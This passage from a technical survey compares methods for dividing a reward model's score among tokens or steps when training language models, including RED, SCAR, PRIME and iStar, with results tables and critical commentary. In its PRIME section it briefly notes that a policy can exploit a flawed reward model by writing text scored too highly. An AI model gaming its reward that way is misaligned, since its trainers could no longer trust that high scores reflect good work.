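The middle scores cancel, so the changes add up to 1.2, which is the final score of 1.4 minus the prompt's 0.2. The prompt's score is the same for every response, so subtracting it doesn't affect which response is best.

This is potential-based shaping, where the potential of an unfinished response is the model's score for it and the potential of a finished response is zero. The best policy therefore stays the same no matter how wrong the scores for unfinished responses are.

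RED avoids the problem with X and Y, because a token's reward depends only on the text up to that token. If training adds up the rewards from a token onwards, the sum is the final score minus the score just before that token. The subtracted score is the same whichever token comes next, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update, but it can make updates less noisy. PPO relies partly on a learned estimate of future reward, so where the rewards are placed can still affect how quickly PPO learns.

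Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering with Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses. GPT-4 produced the rankings, though Li and colleagues describe them as human judgements. The table shows the average score from the reward model after PPO training, and how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better or worse than those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Reward, ordinary PPO | Reward, attention | Reward, RED | Wins–losses, ordinary PPO | Wins–losses, RED |
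|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | 33.5%–31.5% | 59.5%–20.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 38.0%–25.5% | 44.5%–31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | – | 4.50 | 28.5%–22.0% | 33.5%–28.5% |

RED raised the reward every time, but GPT-4 judged the outputs clearly better only for the oldest model, LLaMA. With the other two, RED both won and lost more often, so the margin barely changed. Attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO in both tests. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the preferences came from people, RED again raised the reward for all three models. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 56.5% to 65.5% for LLaMA and from 61.5% to 67.0% for Qwen2.5, but fell from 79.0% to 78.5% for Llama 3.

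### Scores for unfinished text

RED depends on partial scores that the reward model was not trained to produce. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and still give unfinished ones any scores. If it gave every unfinished response a score of zero, for example, RED would put the entire score on the last token, which is what RED is meant to avoid. The LSTM in *RUDDER*, by contrast, is trained to predict the final total at every step.

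A real network probably won't give completely arbitrary scores, because what it learns from complete responses carries over to similar unfinished ones, though how well is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues got poor results when they scored sentences by nearly the same rule. But they compared the rule with a model trained to score sentences, while Li and colleagues compared it with a single reward at the end, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

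To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on the openings of responses, treating the opening of a preferred response as better than the equally long opening of a rejected one. With unlimited data, the gap between two openings' scores then gives the chance that the response containing the first beats the response containing the second. The later *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains the score of an unfinished response to match that of its best possible completion. Under this method, the baker's faulty line does not lower the score as long as a good correction could still follow.

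### Removing parts of the response

Another way to measure a token's contribution is to remove it and see how the score changes. The result depends on which other tokens are present. Suppose the phrase "never dull" in a film review scores 2, "dull" alone scores −2, and "never" alone scores 0. Removing "never" from the full phrase lowers the score by 4, but removing it after "dull" has been removed changes nothing.

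The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, handles this by averaging over every order in which the parts could arrive. "Never" gets the average of 0 and 4, which is 2. "Dull" lowers the score by 2 if it comes first and raises it by 2 if it comes second, so it gets 0. For a response with $N$ parts, the credit for part $i$ is

$$\sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

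where $S$ runs over every set of the other parts and $v(S)$ is the score when only those parts are present. The credits always add up to the score of the whole response.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these values as rewards. The parts can be tokens, phrases or sentences, depending on the length of the response. To test a subset of the parts, *SCAR* replaces the missing ones with blank spaces and scores the result with the reward model. Twenty parts have more than a million subsets, so it groups the parts and tests mostly whole groups. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of parts.

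They used the same three kinds of task as Chan and colleagues, again with a sentiment classifier for film reviews and human preferences for the other two. The table gives the average reward on test prompts over five training runs.

| Task | Score at the end | Score spread evenly | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Assistant replies | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

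Language-model judges also preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time and to those from attention-based credit 60.3%. For assistant replies, the rates were 56.3% and 54.9%. SCAR's extra scoring takes time. On the summaries, it earned less reward per hour of computing than attention-based credit when the parts were tokens, but more when they were phrases.

In one example, a generated review said that some scenes were "disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". Attention-based credit assignment put much of the reward on the final full stop, while the Shapley values were negative for the words about disturbing scenes and highest, at 4.0, for "moving". The Shapley values match the sentiment well, but sentiment is an easy case because individual words often express it.

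Text with blanks in the middle is even less like the reward model's training data than an unfinished response. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes partial text can be scored meaningfully, which rules out scoring with programs that check only a final answer. Deleting line 2 of the baker's correct solution would leave the answer unchanged, so with such a program the method would give all the credit to the line that contains the answer.

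In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared an approximation of Shapley values with LIME, which estimates each token's effect by fitting a simple additive model to the scores of partly masked texts. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the language model before reinforcement learning.

| Source of preferences | Score at the end | Attention | Shapley values | LIME |
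|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (helpfulness) | 48.7% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 54.4% |
| AI feedback (UltraFeedback) | 57.6% | 61.4% | 53.8% | 59.2% |

No method was best on both datasets, and on the second, Shapley values did worse than a single reward at the end of the output. Koo and colleagues converted all the token scores to positive shares before training, which removed the distinction between helpful and harmful tokens. They then used 25 short training runs to tune a mixture of Shapley values, LIME and evenly spread reward, and the win rates rose to 56.3% and 64.8%.

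### Bargaining between sentences

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing a noisy score very finely can make training unstable. Its method first divides the score among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

To measure a sentence's influence, the method makes up to three copies of the response, each with one word deleted from that sentence. It records how the reward and the sentence's representation change, then fits a vector $v_i$ that predicts the first change from the second. A bargaining rule turns these vectors into shares. It gives each sentence a positive coefficient $\beta_i$ and a utility

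$$u_i = \sum_j \beta_j \langle v_i, v_j \rangle,$$

and looks for coefficients with $u_i\beta_i = 1$ for every sentence. This is based on Nash bargaining, which divides a joint gain by maximising the product of the parties' utilities and so avoids leaving anyone with almost nothing. Each sentence's share of the reward is its utility divided by the total.

Suppose two sentences have vectors at right angles, with lengths 2 and 1. The coefficients are 0.5 and 1, the utilities are 2 and 1, and a score of 3 splits into 2 and 1. If the first sentence had lowered the score just as strongly, its vector would point the opposite way, but the split would be the same. The shares therefore reflect how strongly a sentence affects the score, not whether it raises or lowers the score.

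A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It trains alongside the language model, and its loss doesn't directly reward accurate credit. As Chen and colleagues write the loss, the network could lower it on a good response by giving more weight to tokens that already have high probability under the language model.

Finally, the method uses the shares to strengthen or weaken each token's update, within limits. All the weights are positive, so every token's update goes in the same direction as the update for the whole response. If the baker solution that recovers from its mistake earns an above-average score, training encourages the faulty line along with the rest.

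Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using a reward model and human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons against ordinary training and lost 36.5%. It won 51.5% and lost 38.0% against attention-based credit, and won about 48% and lost 43.1% against SCAR.

The evidence for steadier training is less clear. Early in training, the average change in the training objective from one checkpoint to the next was 0.001 with S2T-RLHF and 0.011 with ordinary training, but the spreads around these averages were larger, at 0.013 and 0.034. Late in training, the averages were 0.007 and 0.011. Chen and colleagues see dividing rewards as a way to make the learning signal less sensitive to noise, and write that its benefit "does not stem from more precise token-level allocation".

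### Better training without accurate credit

Two experiments support the view that dividing the score can help even when the credit is inaccurate. Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards, training still beat ordinary PPO. Chan and colleagues made the film reviews longer. At 140 to 160 tokens, training with a single reward at the end often failed, but training with evenly spread rewards stayed stable.

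How the score is divided among tokens probably matters in some tasks. With film reviews of ordinary length, Chan and colleagues got better results when they divided it according to the reward model's attention weights than when they divided it evenly. Using the attention weights of the language model they were training worked no better than giving a single reward at the end. The reward model's attention weights therefore seem to contain useful information about sentiment. This evidence is indirect, though, because a division can speed up training without identifying the words that a person would praise or blame.

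Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, tested whether it helps to separate good tokens from bad ones. They started from a process reward model's score for each step of a solution, not from a model trained on pairs of whole outputs. They used gradients to estimate, in a single pass, how much the score would change if each token were replaced with a blank one. One version of the method used only the size of each estimate to strengthen the step's reward or penalty. The other also used the sign, rewarding tokens that raised the score and penalising tokens that lowered it.

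The version that ignored the sign worked better. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 40.3%, compared with 28.8% when training used only checked answers, though some of that gain may come from the process reward model itself. Wu and colleagues suspect the signed version did worse because the positive and negative amounts within a step don't balance. Another possibility is that the estimates are more reliable for finding which tokens matter than for finding which ones are wrong.

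## Implicit process reward models and their use in reinforcement learning

A response's log-ratio reward is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so it doesn't need the separate rule that other methods use to divide a reward model's score among tokens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used this to build what they call an implicit process reward model, which needs no step labels. They trained a language model to score complete solutions by its log-ratio, then computed the same log-ratio for unfinished ones.

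Let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of a response, $\pi$ the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the score of this prefix is

$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}.$$

A step's reward is the change in prefix score over that step, which equals the sum of the log-ratios of the step's tokens. Rafailov and colleagues had already interpreted these rewards as advantages when the model is trained with DPO. Yuan and colleagues argue that a similar interpretation holds regardless of the loss used to train the model.

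### Proposition 3.1

Their argument rests on Proposition 3.1, which relates the score of a prefix to the scores of complete responses. If $r(y)$ is the log-ratio reward of a complete response, then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

The average is over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. To prove the formula, write $z$ for the ending. Since $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the average equals

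$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi(y_{\le t})\,\pi(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = \frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_z \pi(z \mid y_{\le t}).$$

The reference model's probabilities for the ending cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for all endings add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_t$.

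The proof assumes only that both models eventually stop generating text and that the reference model can generate any output the trained model can. It doesn't use correct answers, preferences or training, so the proposition holds for practically any two language models, including bad ones.

For example, suppose that after line 1 of the baker problem the reference model writes the correct second line with probability 0.8 and the faulty one with probability 0.2. A badly trained model writes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise behaves like the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the correct line scores −0.69 and the faulty line +1.10. Every complete solution with the faulty line also scores 1.10, so the proposition holds exactly. The prefix score is consistent with the model's own score for whole responses, but both wrongly favor the faulty line.

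Yuan and colleagues describe the prefix score as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but this reward is the model's own, and the exponential gives extra weight to endings with high rewards. They show that the prefix score lies between the average reward of the reference model's endings and the highest reward of any ending. For fixed rewards, the score is close to the average when $\beta$ is large and close to the highest when $\beta$ is small.

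They used $\beta = 0.05$, at which a prefix's score can be close to the highest score among its possible completions. Suppose a perfect model scores every right solution exactly 1 point above every wrong one. Relative to a wrong solution, the prefix ending in A's correct second line, which leads to the right answer 95% of the time, scores 0.997. The prefix ending in B's faulty second line, which leads to the right answer 10% of the time, still scores 0.885. Most of the blame then falls on B's last line, as it did for DPO with a small $\beta$. If right and wrong solutions were closer in score, each prefix's score would be closer to the ordinary average over its completions.

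Yuan and colleagues also argue that the prefix score should be more accurate than labels from sampled continuations. They consider the hard label (whether any continuation succeeds) too generous and the soft label (the fraction that succeed) too harsh, so a score between them may avoid both errors. However, the bounds in their proof come from the model's own rewards, while sampled labels come from checked answers. A model with the wrong rewards can therefore satisfy the bounds and still be less accurate than either label.

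The proposition would be more useful if the model scored every possible ending correctly, because the prefix score would then reflect the real prospects of success. Training covers only a few solutions per problem, so whether the model scores the other endings correctly needs to be tested. Zhang likewise treats ratios between policies as proxies for credit unless researchers calibrate them against actual continuations or interventions.

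### Pairs and separate labels

Because the proposition doesn't depend on the loss, Yuan and colleagues could train on pairs or on separate outcome labels. The pairwise version is ordinary DPO, with a right solution preferred to a wrong one. The other main version uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. With $l = 1$ for a right answer and $l = 0$ for a wrong one, it is

$$L = -\,l \log \sigma\big(r(y)\big) - (1-l)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r(y))\big).$$

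Cross-entropy can use every labelled solution, even if each problem has only one. DPO needs both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, so it was undertrained when Yuan and colleagues gave it only two solutions per problem.

Cross-entropy has a different weakness. Applied to the bare prompt, the proposition implies that $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ averages exactly 1 over the reference model's responses. If half of those responses are correct, the ratio can average at most 2 among the correct ones. With $\beta = 0.05$, their average reward is then at most 0.035, which corresponds to only a 51% predicted chance of being correct. The model can exceed this limit on the solutions it trains on, but not on average across the reference model's correct solutions. DPO doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards, and the wrong solution's reward can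 fall as far as necessary.

### Choosing among solutions to MATH problems

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on about 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. All the labels came from checking answers. The same Llama model was both the reference model and the starting point for training.

They tested the models with best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems. Three language models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. A solution's score was the lowest reward among its steps. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions over the nine combinations of language model and number of solutions.

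| Method of choosing a solution | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection (one solution per problem) | 39.1% |
| Implicit model, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| Untrained Llama model | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.8% |
| Implicit model, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Implicit model, cross-entropy with balanced labels | 49.0% |
| Implicit model, NCA loss | 49.4% |
| Implicit model, DPO loss | 50.4% |

KTO is another loss for separately labelled solutions, and NCA is another for pairs. Balanced cross-entropy used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling continuations and checking their answers. Yuan and colleagues built their own version of Math-Shepherd from the same problems and solutions, so its 47.8% is a fairer comparison than the officially released model's 45.6%.

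The implicit models took much less computation to develop. Collecting the data and training Math-Shepherd took about 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy model, mainly because of the sampled continuations. Using an implicit model takes more computation, since two language models have to process each solution. Including the time to write the solutions, best-of-N selection with an implicit model took about 1.5 times as long as with an ordinary reward model when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, but only 1.1 times as long when a 70-billion-parameter model did.

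The untrained Llama model, scoring solutions by its plain log-probabilities, reached 45.8% (third row of numbers in the table). This is 6.7 points above no selection, compared with a gain of 11.3 points for the DPO version. Most of the improvement was available without any outcome labels, which makes the training look less impressive.

The DPO version's result hardly changed, at about 50.3%, when the reference model was removed from both training and scoring. Yuan and colleagues note that the proposition still applies, because having no reference model is equivalent to using one that gives every token the same probability. But the prefix score is then an average over endings made of random tokens, which is useless as an estimate of success. The ranking evidently worked well even though the prefix score was not a sensible expectation.

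They suggest why the reference model may even be harmful. A good step that is likely under both models has a small log-ratio, and a bad step that is unlikely under both may not have a very low one. They think this is desirable in reinforcement learning, where steps the policy is already likely to take need little further reinforcement, but undesirable for choosing among solutions.

Adding step labels didn't help. When Yuan and colleagues trained the DPO version further on step labels from their Math-Shepherd data, its average fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. (Their table prints averages of 49.3% and 49.2%, which don't match its nine results.) They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best. Their printed loss also uses the absolute value of a step's reward, so it could push a correct step's negative reward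 further below zero. Human step labels might give a different result.

Training to score solutions also made most versions of the model worse at writing them. The original Llama model solved 45.2% of the problems directly, while the DPO version solved 25.8% and the cross-entropy version 28.6%. The KTO version was the worst at choosing solutions but the only one that improved at writing them, solving 46.6%.

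None of these results shows whether the step rewards find mistakes. Best-of-N selection checks only the chosen solution's final answer. In the baker problem, a model would correctly choose A over B whether it gave its lowest score to B's faulty second line or to B's correct first division, 66 ÷ 6 = 11. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a mismatch between training on complete responses and scoring prefixes, and later tests on ProcessBench examine how this mismatch affects error localisation.

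Implicit models remain a common baseline. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) includes one but has to format its inputs differently, because extra markers between steps would change the token probabilities that determine the rewards.

### PRIME: updating the reward model during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy learns to write text unlike the reward model's training data. Updating a process reward model normally requires new step labels throughout training, but an implicit model needs only outcome labels, which reinforcement learning with checked answers already produces. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on this idea, called PRIME.

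The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of the same language model. Each round of training then has five stages:

1. The policy writes several responses to each problem (four in the main experiments), and a program checks them. A mathematics solution gets 1 or 0, and a computer program gets the fraction of tests it passes.
2. The algorithm drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
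3. The reward model computes a log-ratio reward for every token.
4. The reward model trains on the new outcome labels with the cross-entropy loss.
5. The policy trains on a combination of the token rewards and the outcome rewards.

For token $t$ of response $i$, out of $K$ responses to the same problem, the advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j).$$

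Here $r_\phi(y_s^i)$ is a token's log-ratio reward, $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average token reward in another response, and $r_o$ is the checked result. The outcome part subtracts the average result of the other responses from each response's result. If one of four solutions is right, it gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. The process part subtracts the average token reward of the other responses from each token's reward, then adds up the differences from token $t$ onwards. Without discounting, if the rewards of the last 300 tokens add up to 0.5 and the average to subtract is 0.001, this part is 0.5 − 300 × 0.001 = 0.2.

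### PRIME's results

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. The model averaged 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 240 training steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome rewards alone in 40% as many steps. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but training was about twice as fast overall. A longer run of 592 steps reached 43.9%.

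PRIME improved results with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each response with the other responses to the same problem. PRIME also raised the average from 36.0% to 37.8% with REINFORCE, from 36.1% to 37.8% with GRPO and from 35.8% to 39.4% with PPO.

Updating the reward model as the policy changed made it more accurate. When Cui and colleagues instead trained a separate implicit model on 500,000 extra solutions and froze it, it was at first better than the updated models at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed. The best results came from a reward model that started as a copy of the policy, although all its rewards were zero at first.

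Several other choices made little difference. After 96 steps, a version that trained the reward model on pairs with the DPO loss averaged 32.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 32.3% with cross-entropy. In another comparison, the averages were 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% with reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Recomputing the token rewards after each update of the reward model made them better at distinguishing right from wrong responses, but the policy learned no faster.

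Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues that estimates the value of each intermediate step by sampling continuations. On a small model trained for 96 training steps, PRIME reached 18.8% accuracy in 1.2 hours and VinePPO reached 18.4% in 13.9 hours, so estimating step values directly did not improve accuracy in this comparison.

### The source of PRIME's gain

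All these comparisons measure whole responses, including what Cui and colleagues call the accuracy of the process reward model, which is how often it scores a right solution above a wrong one. One ablation is more informative about the token rewards. It compares using the implicit model to supply rewards with using it as a value model, whose prefix scores are subtracted from the outcome reward as a baseline.

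With no discounting, the token rewards from $t$ onwards add up to the score of the whole response minus the score of the prefix before $t$. For REINFORCE, the two advantages are therefore

$$A_t^{\text{reward}} = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}, \qquad A_t^{\text{value}} = r_o(y) - q_{t-1}.$$

They differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, a single number for the whole response. The prefix score appears in both and, as with RED, affects only how noisy the updates are.

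| Use of the implicit model with REINFORCE | AIME 2024 | Average of the six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome rewards only) | 6.7% | 40.8% |
| Value model | 16.7% | 40.0% |
| Token rewards | 6.7% | 42.9% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the large difference in its column is three problems. On the other benchmarks, the prefix scores alone didn't help, but adding the whole-response score did. Cui and colleagues conclude that implicit models work better as reward models than as value models. But the result isn't evidence that the token rewards identified good steps. A more informative test would add $r_\phi(y)$ to the outcome reward without dividing it among tokens.

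Cui and colleagues also describe PRIME as potential-based reward shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if every finished response has the same potential. In PRIME, the potential of a finished response is its score from the reward model, so the shaping changes the total reward. The best policy is still the same if the reward model scores all correct solutions equally and above all wrong ones. If the model makes mistakes, the policy can gain reward by writing text that the model scores too highly.

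PRIME's baseline also changes the total reward. It subtracts the same amount for every remaining token, so when the other responses have a negative average token reward, each extra token adds a small bonus. With an average of −0.001, another 300 tokens would add 0.3, a sizeable amount next to an outcome reward of 1.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related objection that motivated PURE, another method of training with process rewards. Summing many imperfect step rewards also accumulates their errors, and a policy can exploit steps whose rewards are wrongly high. PRIME counters this by continually correcting the reward model on new responses, but it corrects only the total reward.

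### iStar: one reward for each action

An agent that shops online or plays a game alternates between acting and observing its environment's response. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, argue that token-level rewards are too fine-grained for such long interactions and make training noisy. Their method, iStar, treats the agent's written reasoning and the action that follows it as one step.

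The reward for action $a_t$ is

$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the task together with everything the agent has observed so far, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before the current update. The reference model therefore changes throughout training.

The reward model $\pi_\phi$ learns from pairs of trajectories for the same task. For a better trajectory $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, the loss is

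$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{a_t \in \tau^+} r_\phi(a_t) - \sum_{a_t \in \tau^-} r_\phi(a_t)\Big).$$

This is DPO with the agent's actions in place of tokens. The loss excludes the environment's replies because the agent didn't write them. All the labels are automatic. In two of the three test environments, a program decides which trajectories succeeded. In the third, a model rates how well the agent achieved its social goal, and trajectories rated above 6 out of 10 count as better.

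Liu and colleagues state that the loss is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with a reward for each step, and cite an earlier proof for tokens. This is true, but it follows almost directly from writing a trajectory's score as a sum. The equivalence doesn't show that the recovered rewards are the steps' actual contributions.

Random environments weaken the connection further, because the value after an action then depends partly on luck. Changes in value along a trajectory include this luck, but the best policy's log-ratios reflect only the expected change after each action. The log-ratios therefore no longer sum to the total reward up to a constant, so fitting them to preferences over total reward may not recover the true advantages. This problem affects conversations but not box-pushing puzzles. Zhang also shows that when part of the environment is hidden, a record of observations, actions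 and results may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt.

### Combining steps and episodes

To train the agent, iStar runs several attempts at the same task (eight in the experiments) and computes two advantages. The episode advantage is the attempt's outcome reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The step advantage does the same with the step's reward, using all the steps in all eight attempts. The total is

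$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \alpha A^S(a_t),$$

and Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. If four of the eight attempts succeed, a successful attempt has an episode advantage of +1. An action in it whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations below average gets 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so training discourages that action even though the attempt succeeded.

Unlike PRIME, iStar doesn't add up the rewards of later steps, so assigning each reward to the right step matters more, as it did in Yang and colleagues' prompt task.

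The step rewards can also be interpreted more simply than as credit for each step. Like DPO's token scores, they average below zero over the old policy's actions unless the reward model gives those actions the same probabilities as the old policy does. Training on them moves the policy towards the reward model, which in most of the experiments is a copy of the agent's starting model trained with DPO. But this can't fully explain iStar's success, since DPO alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on the social tasks.

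### iStar's results

In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and buys a product that matches a description. In VisualSokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid, where one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The table shows the best validation success rate from each run, averaged over three runs with 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The GiGPO method compares actions taken in identical states.

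| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome rewards only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO, outcome rewards only | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar's lead over GiGPO is uncertain on WebShop, because the standard deviations were 2.8 points for iStar and 3.9 for GiGPO, but it is clearer on VisualSokoban. iStar also reached RLOO's best WebShop score in about half as many training steps, and its agents finished tasks in fewer actions.

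The third environment, SOTOPIA, simulates conversations in which each participant has a private goal, and GPT-4o rates the results out of 10. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are about 2% and 7%, although Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%.

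### Evidence about the step rewards

The ablations provide some evidence that giving different rewards to different actions helps. Each result comes from one run.

| Training signal with RLOO | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| The game's own step rewards | – | 87.5% |
| Step rewards merged into the outcome reward | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| A separate reward for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
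| iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Merging the step rewards into the outcome reward produced a little over a third of iStar's gain in both environments. This part probably comes from a better score for the whole attempt, as in PRIME. The rest seems to depend on giving each action its own advantage. But the merged version also rescales the rewards differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where they are added. The comparison also used a single WebShop run, in which iStar scored 89.1%, above its average of 86.5% over three runs.

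The result is sensitive to $\alpha$, the weight of the step advantage. Success on WebShop was 79.7%, 84.4%, 89.1%, 85.9% and 78.1% for $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. Doubling the weight from its best value removed nearly all the improvement over outcome rewards alone. This suggests that step rewards work only as a supplement to outcome rewards. It doesn't prove that the step rewards were inaccurate, because even accurate ones could do harm if they outweighed the final result.

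Liu and colleagues interpret iStar's lead over the game's own step rewards as evidence that the learned rewards assign credit better. But the game's rewards are a weak baseline. The game gives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.1 for every move, so a push that fills one target but blocks another still earns a reward.

The VisualSokoban reward model started from a text-only language model, although the agent saw the board as an image. The prompt that Liu and colleagues print doesn't describe the positions of the boxes in words, so the reward model would have had to judge each move mainly from the agent's written reasoning. It may therefore have rewarded reasoning that sounded like the reasoning in successful attempts. Researchers could test this directly by using a puzzle solver to mark every push that makes the puzzle impossible, but the ablations compare only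 the agents' success rates.

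## Do the step scores find the errors? Prefix-value training and ProcessBench

No program can reliably mark the bad steps in a mathematical solution the way a puzzle solver could mark every bad push in a box-pushing game, so researchers rely on experts. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first mistake, if there was one. A model gets an item right only if it names that exact step, or reports that every step is correct when the experts found no mistake.

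### How ProcessBench scores a model

ProcessBench has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and half of the solutions in each set have the right final answer. Some models started a new paragraph after every equation and others rarely did, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redivide the solutions into steps of similar size. The annotators could see a reference solution but had to check each step. They counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors.

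In the baker problem, the right response to solution B is "line 2", and "line 3" gets no credit. "Line 2" is also the right response to the solution that copies B's faulty line and then recovers, even though that solution's final answer is correct.

The benchmark's F1 score combines two accuracies, one on the solutions that contain an error and one on the solutions that don't:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{error}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{error}} + a_{\text{correct}}}.$$

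This harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. A model that approves every solution gets 0% on the incorrect solutions and 100% on the correct ones, so its F1 is 0. If every solution had seven steps and every mistake were at step 3, a program that flagged each step at random with 15% probability would score about 16.

Most reward models miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. On MATH, Math-Shepherd, which learns from sampled continuations, found the error in 18.0% of the faulty solutions and marked 82.0% of the correct ones as correct, for an F1 of 29.5. Agrawal and colleagues call this tendency overcredit bias and attribute it partly to training data in which correct steps heavily outnumber wrong ones.

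A reward model gives each step a score, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. The first step that scores below it is the model's predicted first error. Zheng and colleagues used GSM8K to choose the cut-off for two of their models, then applied it to all four datasets. Choosing the best cut-off for each dataset raised F1 by up to 4 points, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

### Earlier comparisons of outcome and step labels

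Uesato and colleagues found signs that outcome labels can teach a model to judge steps. On 913 labelled steps from GSM8K solutions, their outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time.

They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. The definition of value suggests another reason. Line 1 of the baker's solution B has the outcome label "wrong" because B ends in the wrong answer. But most solutions that start with this line succeed, so a model trained on many of them should give it a high score, as a human would.

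Agreement of 85% on single steps is less impressive for finding errors, because the model would judge every step correctly in only 44% of five-step solutions if the disagreements were independent. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics.

Lightman and colleagues found a clear benefit from human step labels on harder problems. Their process reward model, trained on PRM800K, chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

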